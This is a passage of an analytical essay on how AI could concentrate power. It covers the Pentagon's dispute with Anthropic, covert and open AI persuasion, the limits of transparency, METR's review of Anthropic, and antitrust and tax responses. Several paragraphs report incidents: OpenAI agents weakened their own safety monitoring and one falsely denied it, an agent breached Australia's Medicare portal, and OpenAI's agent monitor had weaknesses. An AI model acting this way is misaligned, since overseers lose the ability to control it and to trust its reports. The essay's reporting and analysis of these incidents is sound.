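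On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. By his reasoning, a supplier's safety limits give it a form of power over the military, and the ruling lets the military remove that power by excluding the supplier.

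Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, arguing that it exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

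Neither side has forced the other to give in. Anthropic kept its restrictions and says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, yet its revenue rose by nearly half between the second and third quarters. The department did not get Claude on the terms it wanted, but it could turn to other suppliers.

### The models the government held back

The government has also controlled which models everyone else can use. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's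 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

Congress had passed no law creating such a system. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so the public had little way to judge how officials used it. Mowshowitz, who wants the government to be able to block models, called its first use of the power terribly ad hoc and thought it had permanently damaged relations with US allies.

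### Whether states dominate firms or executives gain power through them

The withdrawals and the blacklisting show that the US government is much stronger than an AI company today. It removed a leading developer's best products from the market for almost three weeks, and the developer complied. This is reassuring for anyone who mainly fears company leaders, and it supports nonplus's view that a chief executive would struggle to get past the government.

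The Anthropic dispute is less reassuring about presidents. The executive branch acted without a new law from Congress and before any court had ruled, and its demand would have increased its own power. If every supplier accepted "any lawful use", only the law would limit automated weapons and domestic surveillance, and the executive's own lawyers would usually interpret it first.

A defender of the Pentagon could reply that an elected government should decide how its army fights, and that a private company has no mandate to overrule it. This argument is strong for battlefield weapons but weaker for surveillance of citizens, because the people being watched include the voters, journalists and judges who are supposed to keep the government in check.

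Competition between AI developers limits what each company can do to its customers, but it also makes it easier for a government to get what it wants, because only one supplier has to agree. Suppose each supplier independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing a demand on grounds of conscience. The government would fail 80 per cent of the time with one supplier, but only 33 per cent of the time with five (0.8⁵).

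Courts still offered some protection. Judge Lin's ruling means a company can refuse and lose the contract without losing its other customers. If the appeals court's reasoning prevails, companies may conclude that refusing is too expensive, and an executive could then gain power through them without issuing a direct order.

### How well AI changes people's minds

A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot might be able to use it to persuade voters instead of fighting them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than survey answers because people gave up money.

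But the advantage was over people, not over other AI models. If rival parties can all use similarly persuasive systems, much of the effect may cancel out. A lead in AI would help most if the leading model were far more persuasive than the others, or if one company controlled access to most of the audience.

Open persuasion also gives people a chance to resist. Someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing for a policy can discount its arguments, look for opposing ones or end the conversation. A chatbot that quietly favours one party seems so threatening because its users would not know to do any of this.

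*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

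One possible explanation is that people rarely ask a chatbot about economic policy and so see few of its arguments, whereas an open conversation can present one argument after another. If so, the covert effect might be larger for a companion chatbot that someone talks to about politics every evening. The experiment also covered one kind of issue for eight weeks, and a government could keep trying for years.

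Even a small effect could decide a very close election. Suppose 30 per cent of voters use the same chatbot and it moves 1 in 100 of them from one candidate to the other. The favoured candidate gains 0.3 percentage points and the opponent loses as much, so the gap changes by 0.6 points. That would not protect an unpopular government from defeat. This is also a high estimate, because people who change their minds about one policy often vote the same way as before.

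### What a larger lead would change

A supplier's power over the government, like the price of a closed model, depends on how much better its model is than the next best one. If Claude were worth 100 to the Department of War and the best alternative 95, Anthropic could extract concessions worth at most 5. If the alternative were worth only 40, it could extract up to 60, and excluding the company might leave the army worse off than accepting its terms. The leading developers' models are close together today, so the dispute of 2026 is weak evidence about what would happen if automated research widened the gap. The government could still seize such a strong supplier or compel it to cooperate, at least while enough officials and soldiers would obey the government.

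The best evidence today is for an executive branch gaining power over AI companies, because that happened in 2026 with existing laws and models. Money already buys a hearing in Congress, but so far it has not given AI companies control of elections. There is good evidence that AI can persuade people openly, but to steer a whole electorate secretly, a company would need much more effective methods than the one Velez and his colleagues tested. To dominate the state, a company would also need more capable AI than exists today. An early sign would be a government accepting a developer's terms because it could no longer manage without the developer's model.

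## Why transparency may not stop power from concentrating

Information restrains powerful people only if someone outside their control sees it, understands it, and is both able and willing to act on it. For example, a government that could no longer manage without one developer's model might fully understand its position and still accept the developer's terms.

Transparency can fail to check power in several ways. A regulator may receive a summary without the test results behind it. A legislator may receive the full results but not understand them. An auditor may understand them but lack the legal power to act, and the minister who has that power may be an ally of the company's chief executive.

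As a rough illustration, suppose each of the four conditions holds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Disclosure then leads to action in 41 per cent of cases (0.8⁴). Perfect visibility raises this only to 51 per cent (0.8³), and if nobody can act, the figure is zero however much the public knows. In practice the conditions affect one another. A newspaper scandal can push a reluctant minister to act, so publicity may achieve more than a confidential report of the same facts.

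### What a fully understood model would leave unchanged

If researchers perfected interpretability, anyone could work out exactly what a model computes and why. That would be a large gain, because people could find any secret loyalty, and a plot like the fictional one by Nathan Reeves would fail at the first inspection.

Even if everyone could see how a model works, the developer with the most customers would still spread its training costs over more sales than its rivals could. The same people would own the shares, chips and data centres. A translator who lost her job to the model could learn exactly how it translates and still earn no income from it.

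Better transparency tools would also help whoever gives the orders. Someone who can find and remove a hidden loyalty in an AI system can probably use similar methods to find and remove a tendency to refuse unlawful orders. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a fully automated drone army could obey illegal commands that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. Generals have good reason to avoid such weapons while the weapons are unreliable, but tools that made them reliable would remove that reason.

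Gunitsky's main objection to automated dictatorship is that the ruler would have to trust engineers whose work he cannot judge. With a perfect inspection tool, he could check that the software running his police would not serve the people who built it.

Outsiders could use the same tool to confirm that a weapon obeys the courts as well as its commander, but they would need access to the weapon's software and a law that said whom it must obey. Without those, the tool helps only the people who already control the weapon.

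### A race that both companies can see

A simple game shows why transparency may not change what companies do. Two companies each choose whether to pace or race. Pacing means waiting for safety checks and outside review before using a new model for research, and racing means skipping them. The numbers are illustrative and represent how well each company does.

| | Company B paces | Company B races |
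|---|---|---|
| Company A paces | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A does better by racing whether B paces (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get by both pacing. Racing would still be each company's best choice even if it could see everything the other did.

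Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any racing it observes. If a company's rival paces, the company gets 2 by racing, down from 4, and 3 by pacing. If the rival races, the company gets −1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Both companies therefore pace.

Here visibility does matter, because the regulator can punish only what it sees. Without a penalty, racing is worth 1 more than pacing whatever the rival does, so the penalty works when:

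chance of detection × penalty > 1

To deter racing, the regulator has to catch it more than half the time if the penalty is 2, but only a little over a tenth of the time if the penalty is 10. If the penalty is zero, even certain detection won't deter racing. The penalty is likely to be zero if the head of government who could impose it wants the company to win.

### When watching each other might be enough

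Supporters of transparency can reasonably reply that companies play this game again with every new model, and each can respond to what the other did last time.

Suppose each company paces until it sees the other race, and then races for ever. Let w be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the present one, including any doubt about whether there will be a next round. Then:

pacing is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − w)

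racing is worth 4 + w + w² + … = 4 + w ÷ (1 − w)

Pacing is at least as good when w is one third or more, which is a modest requirement. Visibility is enough to keep the companies restrained without a regulator punishing anyone, because each company knows its rival will notice any cheating and respond.

Faster disclosure would make restraint easier to sustain. If a company can race for k rounds before its rival notices, restraint can be sustained only if wᵏ is at least one third. For three rounds, w has to be at least 69 per cent. If each round lasts three months, three rounds take nine months, which is the longest delay in Kokotajlo's guess about how far public knowledge lags behind a company's real capabilities.

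The argument fails if one company can end the game. Suppose that a round of racing alone has a chance q of producing a decisive lead, after which the leader gets 4 in every round and the rival can do nothing about it. Pacing then requires:

w ≥ 1 ÷ (3 × (1 − q))

If q is one half, w has to be at least two thirds, and if q is more than two thirds, no weight on the future is enough. Visibility alone should therefore work best while a lead is worth only a few months of extra sales. It would stop working if executives came to believe that automated research was about to decide the winner, which is when restraint would matter most.

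Even if restraint worked, it would only slow the two companies down. They could keep pace with each other for decades and together hold power that nobody else could check.

### Why knowing who is ahead can raise the danger

Some kinds of information could make a race worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

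Suppose two teams have capabilities that also lie between 0 and 1, and each thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. A team that cut its safety further would reduce the value of winning, when it might have been ahead anyway.

If both capabilities are public, the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. Otherwise, the follower could overtake it by cutting its own safety. A lead of 0.1 therefore means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. The average gap between two random capabilities is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that risk increases as teams learn about one another's capabilities, and even about their own.

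Their model has a single race with no regulator and no second round, so it leaves out both of the things that made visibility useful in the pacing game. It also concerns information about rivals' progress. Learning that a rival is slightly ahead mainly gives a company a reason to hurry, whereas a company or regulator that learns the rival has skipped its safety checks can respond to that. A good disclosure rule would reveal skipped checks and less about who is ahead. This is hard to arrange because much of the evidence about whether a company is being careful also shows how capable its models are.

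### Who gets to see the evidence

Companies told the public less in 2025 than in 2024, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The index scores developers on 100 one-point indicators, which cover the resources that went into a company's flagship model (34), the model itself (30), and its use and effects (36). The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven sent reports. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent.

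The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025, partly because the test became harder. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers stopped giving points for vague statements, such as saying that a language model can do "text generation". The 2025 edition also covered Chinese companies for the first time.

Other evidence of a decline does not depend on the scoring. Seven companies submitted reports in 2025, down from fourteen in 2024. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, was one of the top scorers, but it did not publish the computing power and energy used to train its newer model, as it had done before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes a decline in 2025 after an improvement the year before, but the match is so close that the report is probably not independent evidence.

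The scores are a weak measure of power. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, and the other leaders were Writer and AI21 Labs. None of the three is a frontier developer, so they may have had less to lose by being open. A few indicators relate to power, such as those on a model's largest government contracts and on how a company divides computing power between its teams. But the index covers each company's flagship model, so a developer could get full marks for a public model while its leaders used a better one in private.

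METR examined information that the index cannot cover. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

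METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The data included dates when most employees got access to unreleased models, which outsiders normally don't learn.

The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items, which include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company has published some figures on how it uses its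 computing power, but outsiders cannot verify them.

Anthropic said the redacted details could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, since publishing effective methods would help rivals race. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which reason mattered more for any given redaction.

METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated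 an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was literally true, but a reader would have imagined a much lower number.

OpenAI has published much about its agents' misbehaviour, but often late. By 16 October 2026 it had described 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

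A three-month delay is tolerable for a minor breach that is already over. It would be far more serious if an agent had been working for someone trying to take power, because that person could use that time. OpenAI's published cases also involve agents doing things nobody wanted. An agent that faithfully helped an executive gain power would not have misbehaved in this sense, and might never appear on such a list.

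### Whether anyone can interpret it

People with full access may still disagree about what the evidence means. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

The measurements that METR could publish have the same problem. Its main analysis found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

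Numbers can mislead when they are reported without context. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This doesn't necessarily mean the company improves its models 12 times faster, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour still has to wait for the computers to run it, and the experiment may fail. A legislator who saw only the poll figure might miss this difference.

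There is even less agreement on how to measure the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for judging whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. A company can publish good results on a safety test without knowing whether training made the model safer or just taught it to pass. Cotra thinks this is a reason for companies to publish more, since researchers cannot develop standards if they have to rely on judgements without seeing what they are based on. She is right, but this will take time.

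Developers do not always understand the incidents they disclose. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company suggested that the agents might have been too persistent but said it had no satisfying explanation. Without one, the public knows what happened but cannot tell whether to be alarmed.

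Disclosing more information can also make it harder for ordinary readers to use. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American home loans, which come with about 50 disclosure forms that overwhelm borrowers and have not stopped predatory lending. The paper recommends writing disclosures for journalists, academics and charities, who can explain the important parts to everyone else.

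### Whether anyone can act on it

Shen and colleagues studied laws that require developers to disclose their training data. They found three gaps between the aims of such laws and their results, and all three could affect disclosures about power.

A transparency law may require the wrong information. California's AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their training data include copyrighted material. To protect her rights, a novelist needs to know whether her own books are in the data, and the law does not let her find out. Similarly, if a rule required companies to say whether they use models internally, every developer would give the same answer, but the important information is who gives those models their orders.

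A law may also go unenforced. US food labels inspired many proposals for AI disclosure, but the labelling rules were poorly enforced. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 per cent of products in random samples misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later stopped this sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, it won only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

AB 2013 does not name an agency to enforce it. California would probably have to use its general unfair competition law, which allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Anthropic earned that much in a little over a second in the third quarter of 2026. The European Union can fine a company €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue for breaking some of its transparency rules. In the pacing game, the EU's penalty is large enough to matter if officials detect the violation, while California's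 is close to zero unless a court counts many violations.

When the penalty for not disclosing is small, a company can be better off staying silent. Shen and colleagues observe that developers who admit using copyrighted data invite expensive lawsuits, so they may prefer to break the disclosure law. An executive who was secretly reserving a company's best model for a few allies would have much more to lose by disclosing the arrangement.

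The third gap is between disclosure and better behaviour. Customers can punish a company only if they can switch to another one. When US rules required food labels to show sesame, more labels listed it as an ingredient, because firms were less likely to be penalised for listing it unnecessarily than for leaving it out. An AI developer could protect itself in the same way by warning of every conceivable risk, which would make an important warning hard to notice.

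In the METR assessment, the people who had the information lacked the authority to use it. METR saw the evidence but had no power over Anthropic, and it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to ask Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), refusing to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

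The US Congress has stronger powers over an American company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could read the evidence in private, which would address Anthropic's objection that disclosure would help its rivals. They would still need experts to interpret the evidence and enough votes to act on it.

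### Whether those who can act want to

The US executive branch is better placed than anyone to act on what developers disclose, because it can examine leading models before release and has already forced two off the market. But in early November it was still refusing to release information about its own testing framework.

There may be sound reasons to keep some of this secret. Test results could show hackers which attacks work, and companies would share less with officials if their commercial plans were made public. Neither reason justifies hiding the basic rules, such as what officials test for and what makes them hold a model back. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats a company that has refused its demands more harshly than one that has not.

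Companies are currently transparent to the executive, which is not itself transparent to the public. This may restrain company leaders, but it could also help a president who wanted more power, because officials would learn which developer had the most useful model before rivals, courts or voters knew the model existed. A president who wanted the kind of alliance with an AI company that nonplus fears could use these confidential disclosures to decide which company to approach.

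Other governments have different interests. Australia, for example, was planning tougher action on AI within weeks of learning about the Medicare breach. But Australia has less power over a company whose staff, models and main data centres are in another country.

### When disclosure has changed conduct

Publicity has worked in several cases, most clearly when Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October 2026 and the company promised changes within days. All four conditions held: Politico printed the text, safety advocates could explain what was wrong with it, members of Congress could refuse to support it, and some were already backing a stronger bill.

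The transparency index changed what companies publish. For the 2024 edition, developers released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and some set up internal processes for preparing their reports. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training. The next year's results suggest that such gains can be temporary when companies take part by choice.

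Outside testing has also led to fixes. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this.

Anthropic's treatment of automated research may be a further example. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and overlooked how much AI might speed up research at an earlier stage. Anthropic then let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed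 Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in its amended stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

The company said it based this decision on what it expected from future models, so METR's review may not have been the cause. The threshold is also part of Anthropic's own safety policy, which the company can revise.

Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents. This is a bigger sacrifice than fixing a fault, because it delays new models. But the companies may have acted because of what they knew internally, whether or not the public found out.

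In most of these cases the company could fix the problem without losing too much, and it wanted customers, legislators or its own staff to think well of it. None of the changes took any decisions away from the company's leaders. Someone about to gain power that others could not check would care much less about reputation, so these successes are weak evidence of how they would respond to exposure.

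### Why Amodei no longer thinks transparency laws are enough

Amodei used to think transparency was the right aim for AI law. In his June 2026 essay, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary rules, where nearly all the compliance effort could go to requirements that turned out to matter very little. Disclosure would provide evidence that lawmakers could later use to write more precise rules. Anthropic therefore supported the Californian and New York laws, and another in Illinois.

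He changed his mind because he thinks the evidence now exists. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattacks could threaten banks and infrastructure. He now wants the government to treat frontier models more like aircraft, with mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and the power to block a model that fails. In the pacing game, this would add the missing penalty for a bad result, while the tests would still produce information.

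On Amodei's account, disclosure was still useful despite his change of view, as a stage towards binding rules that depend on what lawmakers learned from it. Anthropic's later redactions are awkward for this argument. Five months after he wrote that evidence from transparency should shape legislation, his company withheld from a parliamentary committee much of the best evidence on how fast AI was speeding up the company's own research.

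Amodei's proposed tests, like the draft bill that Anthropic later circulated, cover specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not the use of an obedient model to gain power. He treats that as a separate problem. He writes that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that each will need checks on its power.

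## Responses that change markets and the sharing of wealth

Disclosure does not change who has the customers, computing power and profits. Governments could redistribute some of these by enforcing competition law, widening access to the best models, or sharing the income from AI.

### What competition law can reach

Merger review lets an authority block a deal before it removes a competitor. If firms with market shares of a and b per cent merge, the HHI rises by:

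(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

If a developer with 20 per cent of a market bought one with 3 per cent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would rise by 120 points. In a highly concentrated market, that is enough for US agencies to presume that the merger would harm competition. But if the developer won the smaller firm's customers with a better model instead, the agencies would have no merger to review.

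Deals that stop short of a purchase are harder to classify. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. In March 2025 the CMA decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI.

Authorities can also limit how cloud companies treat the developers and customers that depend on them. On 8 December 2026, the European Commission brought Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest digital platforms. They are the first clouds the act covers. Within six months, both companies must make it easier for customers to move their data and to switch between software services offered on their clouds (Kirkwood 2026, *AWS and Azure Face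 Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). The Commission can fine them up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. It is still investigating whether the act suits cloud computing.

These rules weaken a cloud company's hold over a start-up that wants to leave. They do not make training cheaper or stop a developer from keeping its best model to itself. Stricter rules that separated cloud companies from developers might leave customers paying a profit margin at every stage again.

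In July 2025, a CMA inquiry recommended that the UK consider special obligations for the same two cloud companies. US policy has been mixed. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's order on competition in August 2025 (Axios, 2025), and the law firm Mintz (2025) interpreted the administration's AI plan to mean that other priorities would override much competition enforcement. But Gail Slater, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, told a conference that every layer of the AI industry was open to inquiry, according to the Reuters reporter Jody Godoy. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over dangers to consumers, not over competition, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

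Competition law can do little about the most concentrated markets in AI, which are largely in foreign or state hands. As Akimitsu points out, regulators cannot use merger review to obtain a foreign state's refineries or create a second maker of leading-edge lithography machines. Governments have to use export controls or pay for new suppliers instead. Akimitsu sees room for new suppliers because the concentration in minerals comes mostly from where countries built refineries rather than from geology. China has 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina and could recover gallium from it without opening a mine, but they recover almost none.

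New refineries take years to build, and private firms hesitate to build them when a dominant rival could undercut their prices. A government that got them built would protect its country's AI developers from a foreign supply cutoff, but the same people would still control those developers.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law can also hinder efforts to make AI safer. On 12 September 2026, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call for slower development within hours of its publication. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies. The plaintiffs argue that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition are giving customers less for their money, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).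 Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

Good motives may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule against engineers competing on price, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one expert cites that case to explain why officials arguably are not allowed to weigh safety against lost competition. Most of the experts the Chamber consulted opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted official guidance, such as letters telling companies in advance whether the Justice Department would challenge a plan.

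Opponents suspect the companies of protecting themselves. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking barriers to entry, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Congress has been more open to the idea. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

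The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement on when to release new models is close to a cartel's agreement to limit output. Companies would need a much smaller antitrust exception to share test results, such as evidence that a model can evade monitoring. A law that set the same pace for everyone would avoid most of the problem, since companies would be obeying the law rather than a private agreement. Even the subscribers who sued do not object to the companies asking for regulation.

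### Selling every model that a company uses

Cotra proposes requiring developers to offer any model they use internally for sale to anyone, with a third party checking compliance. This is meant to stop developers from keeping exclusive access to a model, which ordinary competition between products does not prevent. For example, if a developer's AI could find flaws in military software, the armed forces could buy the same AI and fix the flaws first.

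The rule would equalise the quality of AI but not the quantity. Suppose the leading company runs its own copies on 90 per cent of its computing power and sells the rest. All its customers together would have a ninth as many copies as the company. The company could also set a price that nobody would pay. An effective version of the rule would have to regulate prices and reserve some computing power for outsiders, which would involve officials closely in the company's business.

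No government has yet required this of a frontier developer. The nearest precedent is probably a US court's order that Google share some of its search data with competitors, including AI companies.

Selling every internal model would also offer dangerous capabilities to criminals. A developer that hosts its own model can refuse requests and close accounts, so selling access is safer than releasing weights. But safeguards sometimes fail, and a single failure could be disastrous if the model can help design a biological weapon.

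Under Cotra's access rule, a company that could not sell a model safely would have to stop using it. The rule would also slow AI research, perhaps usefully, since executives who wanted to use the model would have to make it safe first. But developers have to run a model to test it, so the law would need to permit testing and forbid other research, although the two overlap.

A milder rule would restrict sales to vetted buyers, such as rival developers, hospitals and security researchers. Whoever chose the buyers would gain power. In the United States that would probably be the executive branch, which already held back leading models in 2026. One commenter on Cotra's proposal thought the government was more likely to partly or fully nationalise the AI companies. A duty to sell would not restrain a president who could decide what the companies sold and to whom.

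### Public computing and open weights

Publicly funded computing would help people who cannot afford to train or study large models. A government would buy or rent chips and let universities, auditors and small companies use them. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of this kind in January 2024, and California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cloud called CalCompute.

The cost makes a public rival to the leading developers unlikely. Anthropic spent about $1 billion on computing and infrastructure every nine days in the third quarter of 2026. A public programme with $1 billion a year would still pay for a lot of auditing and safety research that no company controls. Some of the money would go to the dominant chip maker and cloud companies, so the programme would spread the use of computing power more than its ownership.

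Public computing need not spread dangerous capabilities, because its operators can check who uses the machines and for what. But they could also use those checks to favour the government's allies, so independent scientists would be safer judges of applications for access than a minister.

Governments could spread capability further by paying to train open-weight models or by buying them for their own offices. However, customers do not always choose the cheaper model. Brookings cites research by MIT and Georgia Tech in which closed models had about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue, so customers paid about six times as much per unit of use for closed models (96/80 ÷ 4/20). Brookings attributes closed models' lead to the difficulty of switching. Open models had a much larger share of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026, so customers may now be switching more easily, at least on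 services built for switching.

The objection about dangerous capabilities is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall released weights and users can remove the safeguards. A government could support only models that had passed tests for biological and cyber risks, or only models some months behind the frontier. That delay would do little harm to price competition today, but it would do more if automated research widened the capability gap between those models and the frontier.

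### How much workers would have to own

Competition and access affect who earns the profits from AI, but neither stops income from moving from workers to owners. Workers could make up the difference by owning capital themselves. If w is the labour share, the part of all capital income they need in order to keep 60 per cent of national income is:

(0.6 − w) ÷ (1 − w)

The table applies this to the earlier example in which AI substitutes easily for people. In its last row, AI has also taken over most of the remaining tasks.

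| Labour share | Part of capital income workers would need |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0% |
| 32% | 41% |
| 13% | 54% |
| 0.5% | 60% |

Workers in American businesses outside farming would now need to receive about 24 per cent of capital income to regain the share of income they had at the start of 2000. Some already receive capital income through pensions and savings.

Keeping workers from becoming poorer would cost much less. In the last row of the table, total wages have fallen from 0.6 to 0.48 while output has grown 91-fold. About 0.14 per cent of capital income would restore workers' original income. They would then live as well as before on less than 1 per cent of national income. The owners could spend the rest on whatever they liked, including politics, so a programme that fully prevents poverty can do almost nothing to reduce the concentration of power.

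### Taxes, public funds and capital accounts

A tax on capital income could divide income the same way without changing who owns the capital. At a labour share of 32 per cent, the government would have to collect 41 per cent of capital income and give all the revenue to workers. Amodei has suggested paying for a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

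Anthropic (2026) explains in its Economic Policy Framework why existing taxes would raise too little. The United States taxes labour more heavily than capital, so the government's share of national income falls as income moves to capital. If the rates were 30 per cent on labour and 15 per cent on capital, a labour share of 60 per cent would give the government 24 per cent of national income, three-quarters of it from workers. With a labour share of 13 per cent, the government would collect 17 per cent, and 77 per cent of that would come from capital.

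Total revenue would still rise in the example, because the economy has grown so much. But the government would depend on owners of AI about as heavily as the Saudi government depends on oil, which is the condition Drago and Laine fear. Raising the tax on capital would give people more money but also make the government even more dependent on those owners.

The choice of what to tax also matters. Companies can move profits abroad to avoid a tax on them. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, is easy to collect from a company selling access to its model but hard to collect from someone running an open-weight model on their own machines. It would also raise prices for the small businesses that benefit from cheap AI.

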